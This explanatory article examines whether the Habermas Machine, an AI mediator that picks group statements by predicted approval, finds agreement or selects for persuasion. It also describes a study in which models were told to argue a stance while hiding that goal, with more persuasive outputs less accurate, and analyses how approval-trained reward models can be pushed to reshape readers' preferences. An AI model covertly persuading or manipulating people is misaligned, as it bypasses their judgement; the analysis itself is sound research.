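# AI-written consensus statements: finding agreement or optimizing persuasion?

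## AI mediators and the question of persuasion

An AI mediator is a computer system that takes a group's written opinions and produces a text meant to express what the group can accept. The best-known one is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind built from large language models (the kind of software behind chatbots) and presented in the journal *Science* in October 2024. It is named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that people who reason together under ideal conditions will reach agreement. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments with 5,734 residents of the United Kingdom. The experiments used questions about British public policy, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16 or privatise the National Health Service.

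Interest in AI mediators comes largely from the limits of the alternatives. A citizens' assembly, in which a small, representative group of randomly selected people discusses a policy question, is expensive and slow, and some participants have more influence than others. Online platforms such as Polis reach far more people. But as Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, participants on these platforms vote on short, separate statements, so the platforms capture little of the reasoning behind the votes. An AI mediator works from the full paragraphs that people write and, within seconds, drafts a *group statement*, a text written on the group's behalf for its members to rate, rank and criticize.

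The Habermas Machine produces many drafts and returns the one it predicts the members will endorse most. If some people change their views after reading a text chosen for its appeal, has the machine helped them find an agreement that was already within reach, or has it persuaded them to agree?

### One round, from the participant's chair

In a typical session, a group of up to five people works through three questions in about an hour. Before the first question, each participant fills in a survey, rating her agreement with a fixed sentence on each issue, such as "Taxes are too high", on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". This is her *position rating*.

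Then the first question appears, and she has five minutes to write a paragraph of 10 to 200 words in private. The average opinion was 65 words long, and most gave both a stance and a reason for it. The group's paragraphs go to the Habermas Machine, which sends back several group statements (four, according to *habermas machine*, an explainer on the web forum LessWrong). She answers two questions about each statement. The first, "do you personally agree with this statement?", measures her *endorsement*. The second is about the quality of the argument, whatever she thinks of its conclusion. She also ranks the statements by how much she agrees with them, and a ranked-choice vote across the group picks the winner.

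Next she writes a critique of the winning statement, again in private. The machine drafts revised statements from the critiques, the original opinions and the first winner, and the group rates and ranks them as before. She then chooses between the winners of the two votes and answers a short survey on whether and how the process affected her view. All this takes around fifteen minutes. She rates the fixed sentences from the beginning a second time only after the third round. By then she has spent about half an hour on other issues since finishing the first question, so her second position rating on that question is not an immediate reaction to the text she read.

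The LessWrong explainer reproduces a round on compulsory voting from the supplement to the *Science* paper. The first winning statement acknowledged that compulsory voting might have benefits but mostly opposed it, and proposed that the government invest in non-coercive ways of raising turnout. No participant had suggested that last idea, so a group statement can include a proposal that nobody in the group made.

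Participants generally knew that an algorithm wrote the statements, except in an experiment that compared the machine with human mediators. In that experiment, Google DeepMind did not explicitly tell participants that an AI system would be writing statements, though the consent form said that algorithms would be involved, according to MIT Technology Review's report on the study, *AI could help people find common ground during deliberations* (2024).

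### A mediator between separate rooms

The participant never speaks to the others during the round. MIT Technology Review's report describes people discussing their views in groups, but the procedure in the *Science* paper includes no such discussion. Professional mediators call this arrangement caucusing. In a divorce, for example, the spouses sit in different rooms, and the mediator walks back and forth until she has a proposal that both might sign. Tessler and colleagues call their system a "caucus mediator" because it deals with each person privately and then proposes a statement designed to be acceptable to all of them.

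In a caucus, nobody can shout anyone else down, and a participant with an unpopular opinion can write it out without watching the faces of the others. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge some drawbacks, such as the loss of nonverbal cues and of the chance to build relationships. Another drawback, which bears directly on persuasion, is that participants cannot ask a speaker what she meant or press her on a weak point, as they could in an ordinary conversation. The mediator decides which arguments reach the other room and how they are worded. If a participant in the Habermas Machine's sessions changes her mind, nobody in her group has argued with her directly. She may have responded to other members' reasons as the group statement conveyed them, to the way the machine framed those reasons, to the exercise of writing down and defending her own view, or to all three at once.

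### Endorsement, position and belief

People's answers in such a session don't always report what they believe, as an ordinary local dispute shows.

Suppose a council is considering closing a shopping street to cars, and the residents' association has drafted a letter about the plan. *Endorsement* is how strongly a person agrees with a particular text. A resident who signs the letter endorses it, even if she would have worded it more sharply. Her *position* on the issue is whether she is for or against closing the street, and how firmly. A *belief* is something she takes to be true, for instance that the shops would lose a fifth of their customers if the street closed to cars.

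Any one of these can change without the others changing. She might sign the letter she had refused to sign because the association deleted a paragraph she disliked, while opposing the closure as much as before and expecting the same loss of trade. Or she might read a study from a similar town and stop believing that the shops would suffer, but still oppose the closure because her father needs to be driven to the pharmacy, and still think the letter is fine. Or she might keep all her beliefs about trade and traffic but change sides because she has come to care more about children walking to school. If the letter only asks the council to consult residents before it decides, she can change sides without withdrawing her signature.

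Participants in the Habermas Machine's sessions rate the first two of these, endorsement and position, on numerical scales. Each endorsement rating applies to a particular text, and the text changes between votes. If a participant rates the revised statement higher than the original, the most likely explanation may be that the revision suits her better. The position sentence stays the same throughout, so a different rating at the end reflects some change in her or the ordinary variation in survey answers. Beliefs are not rated, so they are recorded only where participants mention them in their opinions and critiques.

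People can endorse a consensus statement without changing their position, as an example from the Habermas Machine's predecessor shows. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) includes three participants' answers to the question of whether to lower the speed limit on roads. One person answered yes, citing pollution and road deaths. The other two were broadly content with the limits, though one of them wanted lower limits in built-up areas and better enforcement. The model's statement began "We believe that speed limits are currently appropriate", then called for stricter enforcement near schools and more education about the effects of fast driving on fuel use and pollution. The person who answered yes might well agree with most of that text and rate it highly, but still want lower limits. The word "we" also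 presents the view as shared before anyone in the group has seen the statement.

Tessler and colleagues say of their own system that people may endorse a group statement because they see it as the result of a fair process, even if it does not fully match their views. High endorsement is therefore evidence that people accept a text, but by itself it is poor evidence of whether anyone has changed their mind.

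### Predicting approval and keeping the best draft

The Habermas Machine has to choose which statements to show before anyone has rated them. To do this, it uses a *reward model*, a program that learns from human ratings to predict how a person will respond to a text. Chatbot developers commonly use a reward model that stands in for a typical user, but the Habermas Machine's model makes predictions for each participant. It takes in the question, one participant's written opinion and one candidate statement, and outputs a number. A higher number means the participant is predicted to agree more with the statement. The developers trained the model on the rankings of earlier participants. The model's only information about a new participant is her written opinion, so its prediction is in effect a guess about how someone with that opinion would respond to the statement.

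A second model writes the candidate statements, sixteen of them in the system that Tessler and colleagues describe. The reward model scores every candidate for each member of the group, and a voting rule combines these predicted scores to choose a winner. Participants see only the winner. To show them several statements, the machine repeats the whole procedure.

Selection of this kind is a way of optimizing, even though it changes none of the sixteen texts. An editor who commissions sixteen headlines and prints the one that test readers click on most has optimized for clicks, even if none of the writers thought about clicks. Similarly, the statement the Habermas Machine produces has, on average, a higher predicted appeal to the group than a candidate picked at random, and this advantage tends to grow with the number of candidates. The question of persuasion therefore depends on what the score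 measures as well as on what the writing model learned to write.

### Persuasion, manipulation and the developers' denial

Persuading someone means trying to change what they believe, or which side they take, by communicating with them. A pharmacist who explains that the cheaper tablet contains the same substance as the branded one is persuading her customer, and the customer will probably be grateful. Manipulation also changes what people think or do, but it bypasses their judgement, for example through a false impression or pressure they don't notice. A shopping site that falsely warns that only two items are left in stock is manipulating its visitors.

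Philosophers dispute exactly where legitimate persuasion ends, and many cases are hard to classify, such as a moving story that is true but unrepresentative, but the pharmacist's case is clear. Persuasion can be legitimate, at least when a person can tell that someone is trying to change her mind and can check the reasons for herself. Deliberation depends on it, since people who could never persuade one another would have little reason to exchange arguments. So finding that the Habermas Machine persuades people would not by itself be an objection to it. It would also matter how the machine persuades them. A statement that accurately sets out another member's best argument is very different from one that omits the strongest objection without saying so, or that reports a consensus the group has not reached.

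The developers deny that they trained their systems to persuade, but their denials differ in scope. Bakker and colleagues write that their 2022 model is "not trained to adopt a particular opinion or persuade others of any one ...". The developers had no favoured position, such as a particular speed limit, towards which they wanted to move people, and the training was meant to make a statement's stance depend on the opinions that the group contributed. Two years later, Michael Henry Tessler told MIT Technology Review that the Habermas Machine "was not trained to be persuasive but to act as a mediator." His claim is broader, because a system could be highly persuasive without favouring any side.

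The developers' own account of what the systems are for counts against these denials. Bakker and colleagues fine-tuned their model to produce statements that "maximize the expected approval" of a group, and Tessler and colleagues give the Habermas Machine the goal of maximizing group approval ratings. A reader can approve of a text because it is close to what she already thought or because reading it brought her views closer to it, and a single approval rating does not distinguish the two. If some statements do win readers over, a reward model trained on what people say after reading may come to score such statements higher, even though nobody asked for persuasion or had a view to promote.

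Scholars outside the company have tended to describe the machine as producing agreement, which sounds less innocent than "finding" common ground. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, describes it as a tool designed to "generate agreements". Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, calls it a generator of consensus and sees problems with "the very nature of the agreement" that results, but accepts that AI can benefit deliberation. Joongi Shin, a researcher at Aalto University, told MIT Technology Review that systems of this kind could cause ethical problems unless people can see the information that went in as well as the summaries that come out. The concern in the LessWrong explainer is that someone might use better future models to push participants towards one side.

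None of these remarks shows that the Habermas Machine persuaded anybody. But some participants' position ratings changed during a session, and knowing what the developers trained the system to do is not enough to explain why.

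## How the Habermas Machine chooses a statement

In the Habermas Machine, the generator writes candidate statements, the reward model makes predictions about them, and the aggregation rule combines those predictions. The machine's 2022 predecessor had the same three parts but combined them a little differently. It is simpler, so it is a better place to start.

### The generator

The 2022 generator began as Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Chinchilla had only learned to continue text. At first, Bakker and colleagues prompted it with a few sentences in the style of a citizens' jury report, followed by the question and the group's opinions, and took whatever it wrote next as a candidate statement. Later prompts also included three earlier sets of opinions with their statements as examples.

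Participants rated these candidates for agreement and quality, each on a seven-point scale. The researchers then trained Chinchilla to produce text like the candidates with high quality ratings, a technique called supervised fine-tuning. They give the threshold as an average quality rating of 6 or higher in the main text, but in the appendix they apply that threshold only to the examples used to check the model's progress and include training examples rated above 5. After two rounds they had 3,880 training examples.

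The researchers did not use the agreement ratings to choose these examples, because they wanted the generator to keep writing statements with different stances for the later selection step. The generator therefore learned to imitate well-written statements, whether or not they were popular. But approval still influenced the generator indirectly. When the researchers put earlier statements into a prompt as examples, they drew them from the ten that ranked highest for group agreement. And in the second round, participants saw only statements that a reward model had picked out of sixteen for their predicted appeal, and the new training examples were the well-written ones among these.

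Bakker and colleagues ran this loop twice, writing candidates, collecting ratings and retraining both models. They stopped because ratings were expensive and the second round had improved the models only slightly.

### Predicting one person's agreement

The reward model in the 2022 system was another copy of Chinchilla, with an extra final layer that outputs a single number. It scored each statement for one participant at a time, as the later model does.

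To train the reward model, Bakker and colleagues turned ratings into comparisons. Each participant rated six candidates per question, which makes fifteen pairs. The researchers discarded pairs whose agreement ratings differed by a point or less, and all ratings from about a third of the participants, who had given inconsistent answers when they rated the same statements twice. That left 10,434 pairs. Training adjusted the model until, given a participant's opinion, it usually scored the statement she preferred higher than the other one in the pair. For some of the six statements, the researchers had silently withheld one or two members' opinions from the generator, so the model also learned from people's ratings of statements that took no account of their views.

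The finished model predicted preferences better than simple rules such as always choosing the longest statement or the one that shared the most words with the participant's opinion. So it had learned something beyond overlap in wording.

Each training comparison involves two statements and one reader, so training determines only the differences between the scores for that reader. If the model added ten to every score for one participant, its predictions about which statements she prefers would not change. This matters when the scores of several people have to be combined.

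### From individual scores to a group choice

The 2022 system also wrote sixteen candidates, but it combined the members' predicted scores with a formula from welfare economics. If u₁ to uₙ are the predicted agreement scores of the n members, the group's welfare is

W_α(u₁, …, uₙ) = [ (u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n ]^(1/(1−α))

The system returned the candidate with the highest W. α (alpha) controls how much extra weight the least satisfied members get. When α is 0, W is the ordinary average, which economists call the utilitarian rule. When α is 1, the formula would divide by zero, so W is instead the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n scores. This is the Nash rule. As α grows without limit, W approaches the lowest score in the group. This is the Rawlsian rule, named after the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for judging social arrangements by how they treat the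 worst-off.

Suppose there are three participants and two candidate statements, A and B. The reward model predicts scores of 7, 6 and 2 for A, and 5, 5 and 4 for B. Two participants would be very pleased with A and the third would reject it, while none of them would feel strongly about B.

| Rule | Statement A | Statement B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (α = 0) | 5.00 | 4.67 | A |
| Geometric mean (α = 1) | 4.38 | 4.64 | B |
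| Minimum (α → ∞) | 2 | 4 | B |
| Majority vote | 2 votes | 1 vote | A |

The choice changes from A to B when α is just below 0.6, even though the participants and the texts are the same. The group gets a different statement because the people who run the system have decided how much one person's strong objection should weigh against two people's enthusiasm.

In practice the rule made less difference than this example suggests. Bakker and colleagues ran an experiment in which the system chose statements by the mean, the geometric mean or the minimum, and participants rated the results. Contrary to expectation, statements chosen by the mean did not have the best average rating, and statements chosen by the minimum did not get the best ratings from the least satisfied members. The only statistically significant difference was that the least satisfied members rated statements chosen by the mean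 higher than those chosen by the minimum.

Bakker and colleagues suggest that the three rules led to much the same outcome because the mean was already selecting statements that pleased dissenters. The arbitrary starting points of the scores may also have contributed. Adding ten to all of one person's scores doesn't change which statement wins under the mean, since every statement's average rises by the same amount. Under the minimum, it can stop her scores from affecting the choice, because someone else's score will always be lower. Unless the researchers first put everyone's scores on a common scale, the minimum may often have protected the wrong person.

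### The simulated election of 2024

For the Habermas Machine, the developers stopped combining different people's scores by adding or multiplying them. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues call it a "questionable assumption" that the strength of one person's preference can be weighed directly against another's, and they note that a system that does this may reward participants who exaggerate. The 2024 machine uses the scores only to rank the candidate statements for each person, then treats those rankings as votes to choose a winner.

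The generator is again a fine-tuned 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. The personalized reward model has 1.4 billion parameters. Tessler and colleagues trained it on people's rankings of the statements, using the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons. If the reward model assigns two statements scores of s and t for a participant, the predicted probability that she ranks the first above the second is e^s / (e^s + e^t). Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, a lead of one point gives 73 per cent and a lead of two points gives 88 per cent.

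The machine combines the predicted rankings of its sixteen candidate statements by the Schulze method, which compares the candidates two at a time and counts how many people prefer each one. A candidate that beats every other candidate wins. Sometimes no candidate does, because majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. The method then compares chains of victories leading from one candidate to another, treating each chain as only as strong as its narrowest victory. It chooses the candidate whose strongest chain to each rival is at least as strong as that rival's strongest chain back.

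With only two candidates, this is a majority vote. In the example with three participants, A wins by two votes to one. The third participant's 2 counts the same as a 4 would, since either number puts A below B in her ranking.

Tessler and colleagues chose the Schulze method, which has a property called independence of clones, so that very similar candidates do not split the vote. This matters more here than in a political election because the sixteen candidates come from the same model and the same few paragraphs, so many of them will probably be near-copies. Suppose five people each vote for their favourite of four drafts. Three of the drafts are slightly different versions of a proposal to lower the voting age, and the fourth opposes the change. Three people prefer any of the first three drafts to the fourth, but each has a different favourite. The other two people vote for the fourth draft,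 and it wins although most of the group likes it least. Under the Schulze method, each of the three similar drafts beats the fourth by three votes to two, so the fourth cannot win.

The same property can also do harm, as Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) show in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*. Suppose a generator writes 99 neutral statements that everyone regards as interchangeable and one that insults a minority. If slightly more than half of the group likes the insulting statement best, it wins, and the 99 neutral ones count no more than one would. Chooi and colleagues also call the property brittle, because it strictly holds only when every voter treats the similar statements alike. Drafts that differ by a sentence can still affect the result unpredictably.

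They object mainly that the Schulze method is majoritarian and so a poor fit for a machine meant to find common ground. Tessler and colleagues found that minority opinions influenced the winning statements on average across many groups, but this doesn't guarantee that a dissenter in a particular group will influence its statement.

### What sixteen drafts do that one does not

If the predicted appeal of the drafts followed a bell curve, the best of four would on average be about one standard deviation above the typical draft, the best of sixteen about 1.8, and the best of thirty-two about 2.1. On this estimate, the first few drafts add the most, and each doubling after that adds less. The figures are only a rough guide, because an election has no single score to maximize.

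*habermas machine*, the LessWrong explainer, describes a process in which participants rank four statements. Each statement has already won its own simulated election, so the machine has written 64 drafts before anyone votes. The simulated elections and the group's real vote both use the Schulze method, and the machine repeats the whole procedure for the revised statements. The number of drafts is easy to change, and Tessler and colleagues give 32 as an example in their 2026 paper, but participants have to wait while the machine writes them. In the 2022 experiments, the system generated candidates live and participants waited up to two minutes.

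More drafts help only if they differ. If all sixteen say much the same thing, it hardly matters which one wins. Bakker and colleagues shuffled the order of the opinions in the prompt for every draft, partly to get more variety.

A draft can rank first because the group would like it or because the reward model overrates it, and a larger pool contains more overrated drafts. Similarly, the top scorer among a thousand exam candidates probably owes more to lucky guesses than the top scorer among ten. A larger pool also makes any trait that raises the predicted score more common among the winners. If persuasive text gets higher scores, generating more drafts selects more strongly for persuasiveness, even though the generator hasn't changed.

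### The human judgments behind the scores

What the reward model can measure depends on the answers it was trained on and when people gave them. The two systems used the following information from participants.

| What participants provided | When | Use in the 2022 system | Use in the 2024 system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written opinion | Before reading any statement | Input to both models | Input to both models |
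| Quality rating | Straight after reading a statement | Chose examples for the generator | Chose examples for the generator and helped to train the reward model |
| Agreement or endorsement rating | Straight after reading a statement | Trained the reward model | Measured results |
| Ranking of statements | After reading several statements | Not collected | Trained the reward model and picked the winner in a session |
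| Written critique | After the first vote | Not collected | Input for revised statements |
| Position rating | Before deliberation and, in 2024, again at the end of the session | Measured disagreement | Measured disagreement and change |

The developers trained their reward models on how people judged a statement within minutes of reading it, with their own opinion still fresh in their minds. The position ratings in the table were only measurements. Neither paper describes using them in training, so the developers did not reward a statement because its readers later changed sides. Training a reward model on changes of belief would have required the second position rating, which the developers did not collect in the 2022 experiments.

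The table also shows why the machine's predictions are more personal than its writing standards. The reward model learned what a person with a particular opinion tends to like from agreement ratings or rankings. The generator was trained on quality ratings averaged over participants, so it learned what a good group statement looks like in general. In 2024 the developers also trained the reward model to predict whether a participant would give a statement a good quality rating, so quality ratings shaped both models.

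The researchers reported results from different people than those who supplied this information. For the 2022 system, 1,524 participants contributed training data, and Bakker and colleagues recruited new people for every session. For the Habermas Machine, Tessler and colleagues trained the models on data from 2,473 people in 578 groups, who discussed 1,630 questions. They collected this data between January and August 2023, and over the same months gathered data from another 2,673 people to evaluate the machine. According to the LessWrong explainer, they fine-tuned the generator three times, each on about 5,000 examples, and recruited new participants for each round.

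The reward model's predictions of what someone with a given opinion would accept are therefore based on these earlier participants. The researchers recruited most of them through an online platform that pays people for tasks.

### Which part earns the endorsement

Bakker and colleagues tested what each part of their system contributed by removing parts and comparing the results, a method called ablation. One version kept the fine-tuned generator but had no selection step, so it returned the first statement it wrote. Two others used unmodified Chinchilla, each with a different kind of prompt. Participants preferred the full system to all three. On questions about topics that had appeared in training, the selection step raised the odds of a higher agreement rating by about 13 per cent, while fine-tuning raised them by about 49 per cent over the better prompt. On new topics the effects were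 closer, at about 30 per cent for selection and 42 per cent for fine-tuning.

Tessler and colleagues ran ablations of the Habermas Machine with 1,692 participants in 349 groups, over 1,047 rounds of deliberation. According to the LessWrong explainer, they compared four versions: the full machine, the fine-tuned generator without the election, the election with an unmodified generator, and the unmodified generator alone. In 2026, Tessler and colleagues wrote of these tests that the simulated election was "most responsible" for the statements that groups endorsed highly.

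The two results are compatible because nearly all of the selection step changed between them. The later reward model learned directly from rankings, and the election replaced the welfare formula. Statements chosen through the selection step don't always win, however. In the round on compulsory voting that the explainer reproduces, the full machine wrote the first winning statement, but the fine-tuned generator wrote the winning revision without an election.

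Still, the 2024 finding matters for the question of persuasion, because the part of the machine that did most to raise endorsement is the part that searches for statements with high predicted endorsement. Optimizing for approval is therefore how the machine gets its results, as well as what its developers were aiming for. The ablations are evidence against the view that people endorse the statements because the machine writes clearly, and that choosing among drafts adds little.

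The simulated election uses both personal predictions and a voting rule, and the reported result does not separate their effects. The 2022 experiment on welfare functions suggests that the predictions matter more, since changing the rule while keeping the predictions made no reliable difference. But that experiment tested three ways of combining scores, none of them the Schulze method, so it does not show what would have happened in 2024 if the developers had kept the reward model and replaced the election with, say, an average.

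### Other ways to choose

Chooi and colleagues propose keeping the general design but choosing the winner from the *proportional veto core*, which gives every group of voters veto power in proportion to its size. If 30 per cent of the participants all prefer the same 70 per cent of the possible statements to a given statement, that statement cannot win. In the example with three participants, the third participant makes up one third of the group. If there were sixteen drafts and she preferred at least eleven of them to A, she could block A even if both of the others ranked it first, which she could not do under the Schulze method.

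They also ask whether sixteen drafts are enough. A generator could write countless statements, and a veto over sixteen of them does little for a minority if the sample leaves out the ones it could accept. By their formula, sixteen drafts have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one that meets the standard when it is relaxed by a margin of about 0.19. In a group of five, that margin almost cancels a single person's veto: she could block a statement only if she liked it less than about 99 per cent of what the generator might write. This is a worst-case guarantee, and sixteen drafts may often do better. But identifying the right draft takes many more samples than just including it in the pool. In the experiments of Chooi and colleagues, the Schulze method sometimes chose statements that fell well short of the standard. ChatGPT supplied both the statements and the imaginary voters' preferences,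 so how often this would happen with real people is unknown.

Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, object that the Habermas Machine addresses fairness only after the generator has written its drafts. If the generator is slanted or tends to omit a certain kind of argument, all sixteen drafts may share that flaw, and voting on them cannot remove it. Blair and Larson's method applies a fairness rule while the statement is being written, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

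In Blair and Larson's method, a separate language model represents each participant, for example by being prompted with her opinion, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Suppose a statement begins "The government should", and the next word could be "ban" or "discourage". The three participants' models give "ban" probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.01, and "discourage" 0.2, 0.2 and 0.15. A rule based on the least satisfied person would choose "discourage". The full method adds up the logarithms of these probabilities over the whole statement and searches several tokens ahead, since a word that looks good now may lead to a bad sentence. They report that it produces statements with better alignment for the worst-off participant than the Habermas Machine does. They also have a version that chooses a statement by lottery, with odds set so that no subgroup could use its share of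 the probability to do better. Other researchers produce several statements instead of one, so that a minority can have its own.

A score of this kind measures how closely a text resembles what a person might have written, which is slightly different from whether she would endorse it. A model prompted with her opinion might assign a low probability to a letter that she would gladly sign but would never have written. The developers of the Habermas Machine tested a similar score. According to the LessWrong explainer, they prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger Google model from 2024, with a participant's opinion and ranked the candidate statements by the probability it assigned to their wording. These rankings matched participants' real rankings better than chance, but significantly worse than those of the small reward model trained on human votes.

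## Optimizing for approval compared with optimizing for persuasion

The Habermas Machine selects statements by predicting how strongly people will endorse them. Comparing it with a system that researchers openly trained to persuade helps show whether this amounts to persuasion. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, built to find out how persuasive AI could become and why. Christopher Summerfield of the University of Oxford is a senior author of that study and of the Google DeepMind papers on AI mediators. The persuasion study was designed to measure a risk, so the shared author is not evidence of a hidden aim. The two projects also share a basic method, which is to write several texts, predict how people will respond to each, and show them the one with the best prediction.

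### A system trained to persuade

The study had three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Most of them talked to one of 19 language models about a political issue, such as whether the country should reach net zero carbon emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. Participants rated their support for a stance on the issue from 0 to 100, just before and just after the conversation. The researchers instructed the model to argue for a given stance, to hide this goal from the participant, and to strengthen the participant's support if they already agreed. They measured persuasion by comparing the final ratings with those of a control group, most of whom chatted with a model about something non-political, such as cats or dogs.

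Hackenburg and colleagues tried two ways of training models to be more persuasive. The first was imitation. They used each participant's initial rating and personal characteristics to predict the final rating, picked out the conversations where the actual rating exceeded the prediction by the most, and fine-tuned models on about 9,000 of these.

The second was a reward model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that Hackenburg and colleagues trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far the participant's opinion would have moved by the end. At every turn, the language model in the conversation wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the participant saw only the one the reward model predicted would be most persuasive. In the last experiment, it wrote 20.

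On Llama models, which anyone can download and modify, conversations using neither method moved people by 7.3 points on average. Choosing replies with the reward model added 2.32 points, an increase of about a third, while imitation added 0.26 points, which could easily be chance. On the leading commercial models, the reward model added only 0.63 points to a baseline of 9.8. The researchers suggest that these models write replies that are more alike, which gives the reward model less variety to choose from.

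More persuasive models tended to be less accurate. The reward model reduced the share of accurate claims in the Llama models' replies by 2.22 percentage points, while imitation raised it by 4.89. Across all the conditions, the number of checkable claims a model made was the best predictor of how persuasive it was, and models that made more claims also tended to get more of them wrong. But the false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. A Llama model told to make up information made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

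Selection was also the most effective part of the Habermas Machine in the 2024 ablations. So sampling and selecting can be a powerful way to optimize text for either approval or persuasion, and the systems differ in what their reward models learned to predict.

### The two objectives side by side

*Approval optimization* means generating or selecting text that people are predicted to endorse, while *persuasion optimization* means generating or selecting text that is predicted to influence their opinions.

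| | Habermas Machine (2024) | Persuasion system (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 16 group statements | 12 or 20 replies at each turn |
| Input to the reward model | The question, one person's written opinion and one statement | The conversation so far and, about half the time, the person's initial rating, reasons and personal details |
| Main quantity predicted | How the person will rank the statement after reading it | How far the person's opinion will have moved by the end |
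| Whose response counts | Every group member's, combined by a simulated election | One person's |
| Stance | Depends on the group's opinions | Fixed in advance |

The same comparison in symbols is as follows. Let y be a candidate text. For a group of n people, the mediator looks for the y that does best under

G(A₁(y), …, Aₙ(y)),

where Aᵢ(y) is the endorsement that member i will probably give y after reading it, and G is the aggregation rule. The persuasion system looks for the y with the highest value of

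P(y) = E[support for the stance after y − support before y],

where E stands for the expected, or average, value. The second formula contains a subtraction and the first does not.

The difference between the two objectives matters most when a reader already agrees completely with a text. The text gets the highest possible score for approval but zero for persuasion, because her view hasn't changed. A mediator can therefore succeed fully in a group where nobody changes their mind, while a persuasion system would have failed.

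A mediator also differs from a persuader in having no fixed stance, but its influence is still not neutral. If four members of a group of five want to lower the voting age, the winning draft probably leans that way. The fifth member then reads a text that makes the others' case in the name of the whole group. If most of the group held the opposite view, the same mediator would probably lean the other way. These influences might cancel out across a country, but the fifth member reads only her own group's statement.

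The two reward models are also less different in practice than their formulas suggest. Hackenburg and colleagues trained theirs to predict several things besides opinion change, including whether participants gave a message a thumbs up and how they rated the conversation for enjoyment, learning, argument quality and empathy. They did this to stop the model from fitting accidental patterns in the data, but it also meant that the model learned about persuasion partly from approval. The mediator's developers never deliberately trained their reward model on persuasion, but it may have learned something about persuasion from approval.

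### Ratings made after reading

People can only rate a statement once they have read it, and by then it may have changed their opinion. The rating therefore has two parts:

rating after reading = fit + shift.

Fit is how much the person would agree with the text if she judged it by the view she held before reading it. Shift is how much the text raises or lowers her agreement by changing that view. The reward model's training data contain only the sum of fit and shift.

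Suppose a participant opposes lowering the voting age to 16 because she thinks most 16-year-olds know too little about politics. The machine could show her either of two statements. The first says that the group is divided on the voting age but agrees that schools should teach more about politics. This is a faithful account, and she gives it 5 out of 7. The second proposes letting 16-year-olds vote in local elections, and argues that people who first vote while still at school are more likely to make a habit of it. Based on her original view, she would rate this statement 4, neither agreeing nor disagreeing. But the argument is new to her and she finds it convincing, so she gives it 6.

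| | Faithful statement | Argued statement |
|---|---|---|
| Fit with her old view | 5 | 4 |
| Shift caused by reading | 0 | +2 |
| Rating she gives | 5 | 6 |

The training data records that someone with her opinion preferred the argued statement. It would record the same thing if that statement had simply matched her old view better. If many participants respond as she did, the reward model will score argued statements higher for people with her opinion. Such drafts will then win more simulated elections, and the machine will to some extent be selecting for persuasion.

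Collecting rankings, as the developers did in 2024, does not solve this problem and could make it worse. A participant who ranks several statements has read them all, so the argued statement may have changed the view she uses to judge the others. If she now gives the faithful statement only a 4, the gap between the two has grown from one point to two. But if another statement argues well for the opposite side, the influences may partly cancel out.

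In the example, a relevant argument persuaded the participant. But the ratings would have been the same if the claim about voting habits had been false, or if the statement had left out another member's objection.

### Preferences that the system can change

In 2022, Bakker and colleagues criticized earlier methods of training language models for treating human preferences as "homogeneous and static". Their own reward model makes a separate prediction for each person, so it allows preferences to differ between people. But it still treats those preferences as static, because it cannot represent a statement changing what its reader wants.

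*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) formalizes this problem. Researchers often describe an AI system's choices as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of possible states of the world, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, and a fixed reward function that scores each step. The paper replaces the fixed function with a family of reward functions, R_θ, where θ (theta) stands for the person's preferences at a given moment. Preferences can change, and the system's actions can influence how, so the same step can receive one score under the person's current preferences and another under her later ones. The paper calls this a Dynamic Reward MDP and uses it to show that existing alignment techniques "may systematically incentivize questionable influence".

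In the voting-age example, the machine's action is to show the participant a statement. By her original preferences, the faithful statement scores 5 and the argued statement scores 4. By the preferences she has after reading the argued statement, it scores 6 and the faithful statement scores at most 5. Someone has to decide which set of preferences counts before we can say which statement the machine should have chosen.

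If the argument is sound, there is good reason to go by her later preferences, because she now understands the issue better and a mediator that held her to her first thoughts would defeat the purpose of deliberation. But a system that always goes by the later preferences can earn a high score by creating the preferences it then satisfies. A cult that made its members happy to belong would do well by this standard. Training on ratings made after reading favours the later preferences, whether or not the developers intended it to.

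The Habermas Machine's incentive to influence people is short-sighted, because the simulated election chooses each statement for its own predicted rankings. The first statement gets no credit for making the second one easier to accept. The incentive would be stronger if developers used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and rewarded the machine for approval at the end of the whole session. Showing a first statement that lost some votes could then increase the reward if it made people more receptive to the next. Bakker and colleagues selected among finished drafts instead, mainly because this let them change the welfare function without retraining the model. They mention other research in which selection did as well as reinforcement learning or better. Selection also has the side benefit of limiting the incentive to change people's minds to a single statement.

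### How far one short text can move a reader

The example assumes that one statement shifts the reader's rating by two points out of seven, which is a lot. The argued statement wins whenever its extra shift is larger than what it loses by fitting less well, so whether the problem is serious depends on how large such shifts usually are.

In the persuasion experiments, some participants read a single message of about 200 words, written by a model to persuade them, instead of having a conversation. Messages by GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 points out of 100, and messages by GPT-4.5, a later OpenAI model, moved them by 6.9 points. On a seven-point scale, which has six steps, this is about 0.4 of a step. Participants had written down the reasons for their initial view before reading the message, much as participants do in the Habermas Machine's sessions, so the estimate already allows for any reluctance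 to abandon an opinion they had just defended.

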